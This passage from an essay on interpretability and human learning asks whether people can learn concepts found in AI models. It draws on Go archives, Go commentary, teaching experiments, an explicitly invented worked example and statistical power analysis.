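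Cerioli and colleagues note that the start of the rise coincides with early search-based programs such as Crazy Stone. But AlphaGo was the first program to beat a top professional, so it's not obvious why professionals would have changed their style to match much weaker programs. The internet is another possible cause, since Beheim associates it with faster change in strategies. The start date is also uncertain because only two four-year periods, or about 300 games, fall between 2008 and AlphaGo's victory.

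Greater tension doesn't necessarily mean better play, since beginners' games have even more of it. Their stones get tangled up in local fights, and tension falls as amateurs improve. Cerioli and colleagues think this suggests that professionals didn't just become stronger but adopted a style closer to that of neural networks. They also found that modern professionals had moved slightly away from the simple habits of a mixed set of tournament programs, which play further from the previous move and make less contact with enemy stones.

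This could mean that professionals learned something deeper than where to put stones, but the comparison is weaker evidence against copying than it first seems. The tournament programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, and professionals had little reason to imitate the weaker ones. Leela Zero, a program they did study, was already close to human players on these habits.

### What commentators put into words

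If players had learned concepts they could describe, those descriptions might appear in commentary. *When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026) studied about 1,900 hours of Korean Go commentary on YouTube from 2016 to 2025. In recent institutional broadcasts, a graph of the AI's win rate was on screen about 98% of the time, but only 2.63% of sentences referred openly to AI or its output. Over the years, commentators named the AI less often and instead read out its win rates and point leads.

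A viewer who hears that Black has an 83% chance of winning learns the engine's evaluation of one position but can't use it to judge the next, so such sentences would fail a description test. Korean commentators also have a new word for the engine's top recommendation, "bluespot", because the software marks it in blue. The word shows that people can name a model concept precisely without understanding it, since knowing the word doesn't help them predict where the blue spot will appear.

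Commentators may explain the engine's ideas more often than the 2.63% suggests, because Kwak identified sentences by keywords such as "AI", "KataGo" and "winrate", which would miss an explanation in ordinary Go terms. He also cautions that commentators may see no need to read out a graph that viewers can already see. A proper description test could use the same recordings. Researchers would collect commentators' explanations of surprising engine moves, give them to strong players without the original positions, and check whether the explanations help those players predict the engine's choices in new positions.

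### Looking for a single concept

None of these studies tracks a single model concept. Move quality, novelty and tension each combine the effects of many ideas, which players may have learned at different times and in different ways. Even if every player grasped every idea instantly, the average over ideas and players would rise smoothly, as it did for Smith and Ell's simulated learners. So the gradual improvement after 2017 isn't evidence that the concepts are tacit.

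Training also changed at the same time. Professionals spent more time playing against programs and got immediate feedback on their decisions. That could have made them better at Go in general, including at applying ideas they already had, much as the chess lessons may have encouraged grandmasters to look for unusual moves.

The archives could still support a more specific test. Researchers could extract several concepts from a Go engine's activations, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, and find positions in old and new games where each concept favours a particular move, excluding positions with familiar corner sequences. If professionals' agreement with every concept rose equally, better training could explain it. If agreement rose for some concepts but not for others that were just as common in the engine's analysis, that would suggest people find the others hard to learn, even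 with years of practice.

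## Combining the tests and estimating their errors

The Go archives mix the effects of many concepts, and nobody assigned the players to different ways of learning. An experiment on one concept could avoid both problems by running all three tests on the same cases and randomly assigning people to the tests. None of the studies described so far did all of this, though several did parts of it.

### Checking the feature before teaching it

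Spending weeks teaching people a feature isn't worthwhile if the feature would disappear when the network was retrained. Paulo and Belrose, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Researchers can check for this by repeating the training several times and looking each time for a feature that responds to the same held-out cases. The agreement between runs is also a sensible ceiling for how closely people can be expected to match a feature. If matching features from two runs agree on 91% of cases, someone who agrees with one of them on 91% has arguably learned everything except what is specific to that run.

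The feature should also affect what the model does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three criteria from Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use this information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. Inserting the information into a case that lacks the property must make the model more likely to mistake the case for one that has it.

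Any large change to the activations can disrupt a network, so researchers should also remove and insert a random direction of the same size for comparison. A feature that makes no difference to the model's behavior is still a model concept by the definition in the first section, and people may be able to learn it, but they wouldn't learn anything from it about why the model behaves as it does.

### Four groups and a second generation of learners

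The experimenter then assigns people at random to four groups:

- The examples group studies cases with the model's labels.
- The description group reads a short text.
- A third group gets both.
- The control group studies the same cases as the examples group, but with the labels shuffled afresh for each person.

Everyone then judges held-out cases from the feature's whole range of activations. The active and inactive cases should match on obvious properties such as size and colour, or people could pass with a shortcut like "large means B". The control group shows how well people do from practice and hunches alone. It would also help to teach everyone a second concept that people are known to learn successfully. If they learn that one but not the first, inattention is unlikely to explain the failure.

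One group gets both descriptions and examples because the two may convey different things. *A picture is worth 717 words* proposes a model of teaching in which words set rough limits on a category and examples refine them. In an experiment by Arseny Moskvichev and co-authors, people taught categories to others. According to the Santa Fe Institute (2023), words and examples worked equally well when teachers could produce unlimited material, and using both worked best. When teachers could produce only a little, words were more reliable. A comparison between examples and descriptions therefore depends on how much of each people get.

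Next, the examples group continues training with feedback, which provides the learning curves for the training-rate test. Those who succeed write descriptions for new people, who judge held-out cases without seeing any examples.

Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, tried this last step with 224 people working in pairs. One member of each pair, the teacher, studied 50 labelled pictures of invented creatures and then explained the category to the other, the student, in an online chat. Both then judged the same 50 new pictures. The students were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers, though they had never seen a labelled example. They also picked up their teachers' mistakes. On average, students disagreed with their own teacher on 11.1 of the 50 pictures and with other teachers of the same category on 13.5.

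All these categories had short rules, such as "purple petals or thorns", so the experiment shows that the method can work for unnamed concepts. A few teachers still described simple features strangely. One who had to convey "no wings" wrote that the bugs were like a worm with a straightened body. A study should therefore use many writers. The students in the experiment could also ask questions, which readers of a written note can't do.

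A note can also list the right cues but leave out how much each one matters. Druhan and Mathews (1989) took instructions written by people who had studied letter strings and turned them into rules for a computer model. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* reports that the model performed nearly as well as the writers after an algorithm had tuned the rules using feedback. Readers could likewise tune a description over, say, 20 trials with feedback, as long as another group gets the same trials without the description.

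### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A network predicts from photographs of leaves whether a plant will survive a drought. One of its features, L, is active in half of the test photographs. The researchers retrain the network five times, and four of the new versions have a matching feature that agrees with L on 91% of photographs. Removing L lowers the network's accuracy from 88% to 81%, while removing a random direction lowers it only to 87%. Inserting L into other photographs changes the predictions as expected.

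The researchers put 40 people with no botanical training in each group. Each person judges 100 held-out photographs drawn at random from a large pool. An answer is correct if it matches L, so the recovered share is (accuracy − 50) / 50.

| Group | What people studied | Accuracy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 200 photographs with shuffled labels | 51% | 0.02 |
| Description | One sentence written by a language model | 59% | 0.18 |
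| Examples | 200 labelled photographs | 68% | 0.36 |
| Both | The sentence and 200 labelled photographs | 76% | 0.52 |
| Examples, after further training | 2,000 labelled photographs | 82% | 0.64 |

These results alone would make L look tacit, because people learned it slowly from examples and the description conveyed little. Next, 30 of the trained people each write notes of 10, 50 and 250 words, and every note goes to a different new reader. A typical 10-word note reads, "Side veins bend towards the tip before reaching the edge." The 50-word notes add that the lowest pair of veins doesn't count and explain how sharp the bend must be. The 250-word notes also cover damaged and unusually narrow leaves. Readers score 61% with 10 words, 71% with 50 and 79% with 250.

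Whether L is unnamed or tacit now depends on what accuracy counts as a pass and how long the description may be.

| Pass mark | Up to 10 words | Up to 50 words | Up to 250 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Unnamed | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| 70% | Tacit | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| 75% | Tacit | Tacit | Unnamed |
| 80% | Tacit | Tacit | Tacit |
| 85% | None of the three | None of the three | None of the three |

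If the standard is 85%, even the trained people fail. They still score far above chance, so their failure does not make L inaccessible. The three definitions don't cover concepts that people learn partly but not reliably, and L is such a concept if the standard is high enough.

The data don't determine which pass mark is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on its intended use, since a rough one may be enough to monitor a model but not to guarantee its behaviour. Researchers face a similar choice when they ask whether a network has learned a human concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly strong senses of "learned", called detection, separation and approximation. Researchers who study people should fix the pass mark and the length before they collect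 data, so that they can't pick the row of the table they prefer after seeing the results.

One could also test whether readers do about as well as trained people. Readers with the longest notes are 3 points less accurate. If people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% interval for this gap runs from about −1 to 7 points, which rules out a gap of 10 points but not one of 5. If the true gap is 3 points, the study would need about 310 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 5.

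The researchers should also score successful learners on photographs that weren't used to select them, as Chen and colleagues did with hip X-rays. Under the same assumptions, the ten of the 40 learners who did best on one half of the test would average about 94% on that half but only about 90% on the other. Using the higher figure would overstate how far readers fall short of the writers.

### How many trials the tests need

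To show that someone is doing better than guessing on a two-choice task, the number of independent trials needed is about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where p is her true accuracy. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| True accuracy | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 29 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
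| 52% | about 4,900 |

To learn about people in general, these trials must be independent, and trials from the same person usually aren't. In the invented study, each group of 40 people makes 4,000 judgements. Because people differ in ability, those judgements estimate the average about as precisely as 1,100 independent ones would. Once each person has done about a hundred trials, adding people improves the estimate more than adding trials.

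Someone who gets 100 of 200 trials right may well have learned a little, because the 95% interval for her score runs from about 43% to 57%. Narrowing the interval to between 48% and 52% would take about 2,400 trials.

Bayesian statistics can measure support for guessing directly, but the result depends on how accurate we assume people who have learned the concept would be. If any accuracy from 50% to 100% is equally likely for them, 100 correct out of 200 favours guessing by about 11 to 1. If the range is only 50% to 60%, the same score favours guessing by about 2.3 to 1. Researchers often treat a ratio above 10 as strong evidence and one below 3 as inconclusive, so the assumed range can change the conclusion.

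### Why "inaccessible" rests on a null result

People can show that a concept is learnable by learning it, but they can't show as directly that it's inaccessible, because the evidence is always that some people didn't learn it under some conditions.

Research on unconscious learning shows how badly this can go wrong. In a popular experiment, people search for a letter T among Ls. Some displays repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those. Afterwards they try to pick out the repeated displays, and if they do no better than chance, researchers often conclude that the learning was unconscious. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 181 analyses of such awareness tests, 78.5% of which were not significant. But when they pooled the 96 results for which they could calculate an effect size, people scored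 clearly above chance, by 0.31 standard deviations.

The individual studies were too small. Half of the analyses used 16 people or fewer, and with 16 people the chance of detecting an effect of that size is about 21%. In one experiment that Vadillo and colleagues cite, people's recognition of the displays was significantly above chance across 96 trials but not across 24. Even the non-significant results showed some awareness when pooled. Likewise, ten small studies that each find no significant learning of an AI concept could, when pooled, provide evidence that people can learn it.

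Discarding people after seeing their scores, which Shanks criticizes in *Regressive research*, doesn't solve the problem. Vadillo and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose search speed and recognition came from the same knowledge. On average, the simulated people were 100 milliseconds faster on repeated displays. Those who scored at or below chance on recognition were still about 70 milliseconds faster, which looks like unconscious learning but results from noise in the recognition test. Researchers would make the same mistake if they selected the learners whose notes had failed and called their knowledge tacit.

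An average near chance can also hide a few people who have learned the concept. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, deal with this problem in studies of unconscious perception by testing whether everyone in the sample is guessing. One part of their method checks the average. The other adds up how far each person is from chance in either direction:

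χ² = Σ 4(xᵢ − n/2)² / n

Here xᵢ is the number of correct answers that person i gives in n trials. A guesser contributes about 1 to the sum. Suppose 20 people each judge 100 cases. Two of them get 70 right, contributing 16 each, and the others are guessing. The average is 52%, which would not differ significantly from chance on an ordinary t-test (p is about .13). But χ² is about 50, compared with about 20 if everyone were guessing, and the probability of a value that high by chance is about .0002. The experimenter could then retest those two people on new cases.

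(Someone who gets only 30 right also contributes 16. She has probably learned the concept but mixed up the two answers.)

Lublinsky and colleagues also warn against relying on Bayesian tests alone. They simulated samples in which a quarter of the people performed slightly above chance. Under several of the conditions they tried, more than 20% of the Bayesian tests wrongly favoured the conclusion that everyone was guessing.

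Even a large, well-analysed study can only support a limited claim. "People can't learn L" should be narrowed to something like "40 adults without botanical training stayed below 55% after 2,000 photographs with right-or-wrong feedback." Botanists might do better, more time might help, as it seems to have done for Go players, and another teaching method might work. In *Position*, Ayonrinde proposes two ways of using a model's representations to teach people new concepts, Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation. A failure with labelled photographs wouldn't show that either of these would fail.

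### Which mistakes are likeliest

| Pair | Test that separates them | Likeliest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed and tacit | Description test, comparing readers with trained people | Calling an unnamed concept tacit because nobody has found a good description |
| Tacit and inaccessible | Example test after long training | Calling a tacit concept inaccessible because training stopped too early |
| Unnamed and inaccessible | Either test, though a good description is usually quicker | Calling an unnamed concept inaccessible because people had only examples of a rule that is hard to find |

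The training-rate test doesn't appear in the table because it can't separate any pair by itself. It is mainly useful for showing when training has stopped helping and for identifying people whose accuracy suddenly jumped, since they are the most likely to have found a rule.

All three mistakes make a concept look more foreign to people than it is. The opposite mistake happens mostly when people succeed by using a shortcut that overlaps with the concept. It is easier to catch, because the experimenter can test people on cases where the shortcut and the concept give different answers. There is no similar way to check whether a concept has a description that nobody has thought of.

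Researchers could estimate how often the design goes wrong by running it on concepts whose kind they already know. Rules like those in Chopra and colleagues' experiment would serve as unnamed concepts, provided the people writing descriptions don't know them. For an inaccessible concept, they could use a cryptographic hash, a procedure that scrambles a file into a number with no recognizable pattern. If photographs that hash to even numbers are labeled A and the rest B, nobody will learn to tell them apart by eye. But there is no agreed example of a tacit concept, now that even chick sexing has turned out to have a largely successful description.

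Suppose the design wrongly classifies 4 of 20 known unnamed concepts as tacit. The estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 44%. A 20% error rate would be a serious problem if most model concepts are unnamed. Imagine 100 concepts, of which 80 are unnamed, 15 tacit and 5 inaccessible. If the design calls 20% of the unnamed ones tacit and 20% of the tacit ones inaccessible, it will label 28 concepts tacit, and more than half of those (16) will really be unnamed. It will label 8 inaccessible, of which 3 will really be tacit.

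### Borderline cases

People can use some concepts only with the help of paper or software. For example, a person could rate each of the many weak cues in a retinal photograph and let a spreadsheet add up the ratings. Whether this counts as applying the concept depends on what the tool does. If the software examines the photograph and reports the answer, the person has learned nothing, but if it only stores and combines her judgements, the experiment can test her contribution. It is probably best to run the test with and without the tool and report both scores.

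Other concepts may be learnable only by experts. A botanist might need ten words to understand a pattern that takes a beginner a page, because she already has names for the parts of a leaf. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly say that the ideal explanation depends on the concepts a person starts with. The same concept can therefore be unnamed for botanists and tacit for everyone else, so each verdict should be reported with the learners it applies to. Averaging the two groups would wrongly suggest that people in general half understand the concept.

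Concepts that take a long text to describe are harder to classify. A long text can turn into a list of examples, and some of the teachers in Chopra and colleagues' experiment described creatures one at a time. Length is also a poor measure of difficulty. A table of a hundred weights fits on a page, but nobody could use it at a glance, while several pages of ordinary prose might be easy to absorb. Experimenters could therefore limit both the reading time and the time allowed for each case. With a minute to read and five seconds per photograph, the 250-word note about leaves might become useless, while the 10-word one would work as well as before.

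### Could people learn every AI concept?

Perhaps no concept is inaccessible, and every failure is just a failure to find the right explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a similar idea the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose implicit explanatory knowledge falls within a certain complexity class. In the weak version, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Neither version covers every feature in a network, since many may be unimportant. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also write that if the principle is true, "Any Machine Knowledge can become Human Knowledge."

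They introduce the term *alien concepts* for concepts that matter to a model's computation but that people fundamentally can't understand, which the principle denies or limits. They argue that if such concepts were common, interpretability research might be unable to succeed. This is a reason to hope the principle is true, but it isn't evidence that it is, and they say they offer no arguments for it. The closest they come is an analogy, which they credit to David Deutsch. Just as any universal computer can simulate any other, perhaps any mind above a certain level can understand the explanations of any other.

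The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because a computer can simulate another only if it has enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people sufficient time, memory devices and other cognitive tools. With no limit on these, a concept could be understandable in their sense and still take longer than a lifetime to learn. It would then be inaccessible under the definition in the first section, which considers only feasible training.

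It's also unclear what "understand" means here. A person can read the instructions for a cryptographic hash and follow every step, so in one sense she understands it completely. But she can't look at a photograph and predict whether its hash will be even, so she would score 50% on Kim and colleagues' measure of understanding. A neural network might contain procedures like this, in which every step is simple but the whole has no pattern that a person could use.

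A different objection is that some knowledge may not have a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe explanations as compressions that help people understand. If a network identifies sex from the retina by adding up a thousand weak cues, there may be little to compress, and the shortest accurate account could be the list of cues. They could answer that this isn't explanatory knowledge, so the principle doesn't cover it. But they haven't yet defined the complexity class that the principle covers, and until they do, a defender can dismiss almost any counterexample this way.

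No experiment could settle the strong version, which is that a suitable explanation exists for every important concept. Teaching people many concepts doesn't show that the rest can be taught, and if people fail to learn one, a better explanation or more time might still work. A mathematical proof might do better, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call for one, but it would first need precise definitions of the complexity class and of understanding.

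The weak version is easier to test. Researchers could draw a random sample of features from a model, giving those with more effect on its behaviour a higher chance of selection, and test each one with the combined design. Suppose people learn 45 of 60 features to a standard fixed in advance. The estimate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 85%, which would support the claim that people can understand most of what matters in that model. If they learned only 15, the result would be much harder to interpret, because people might be able to learn some of the other 45 with better teaching.
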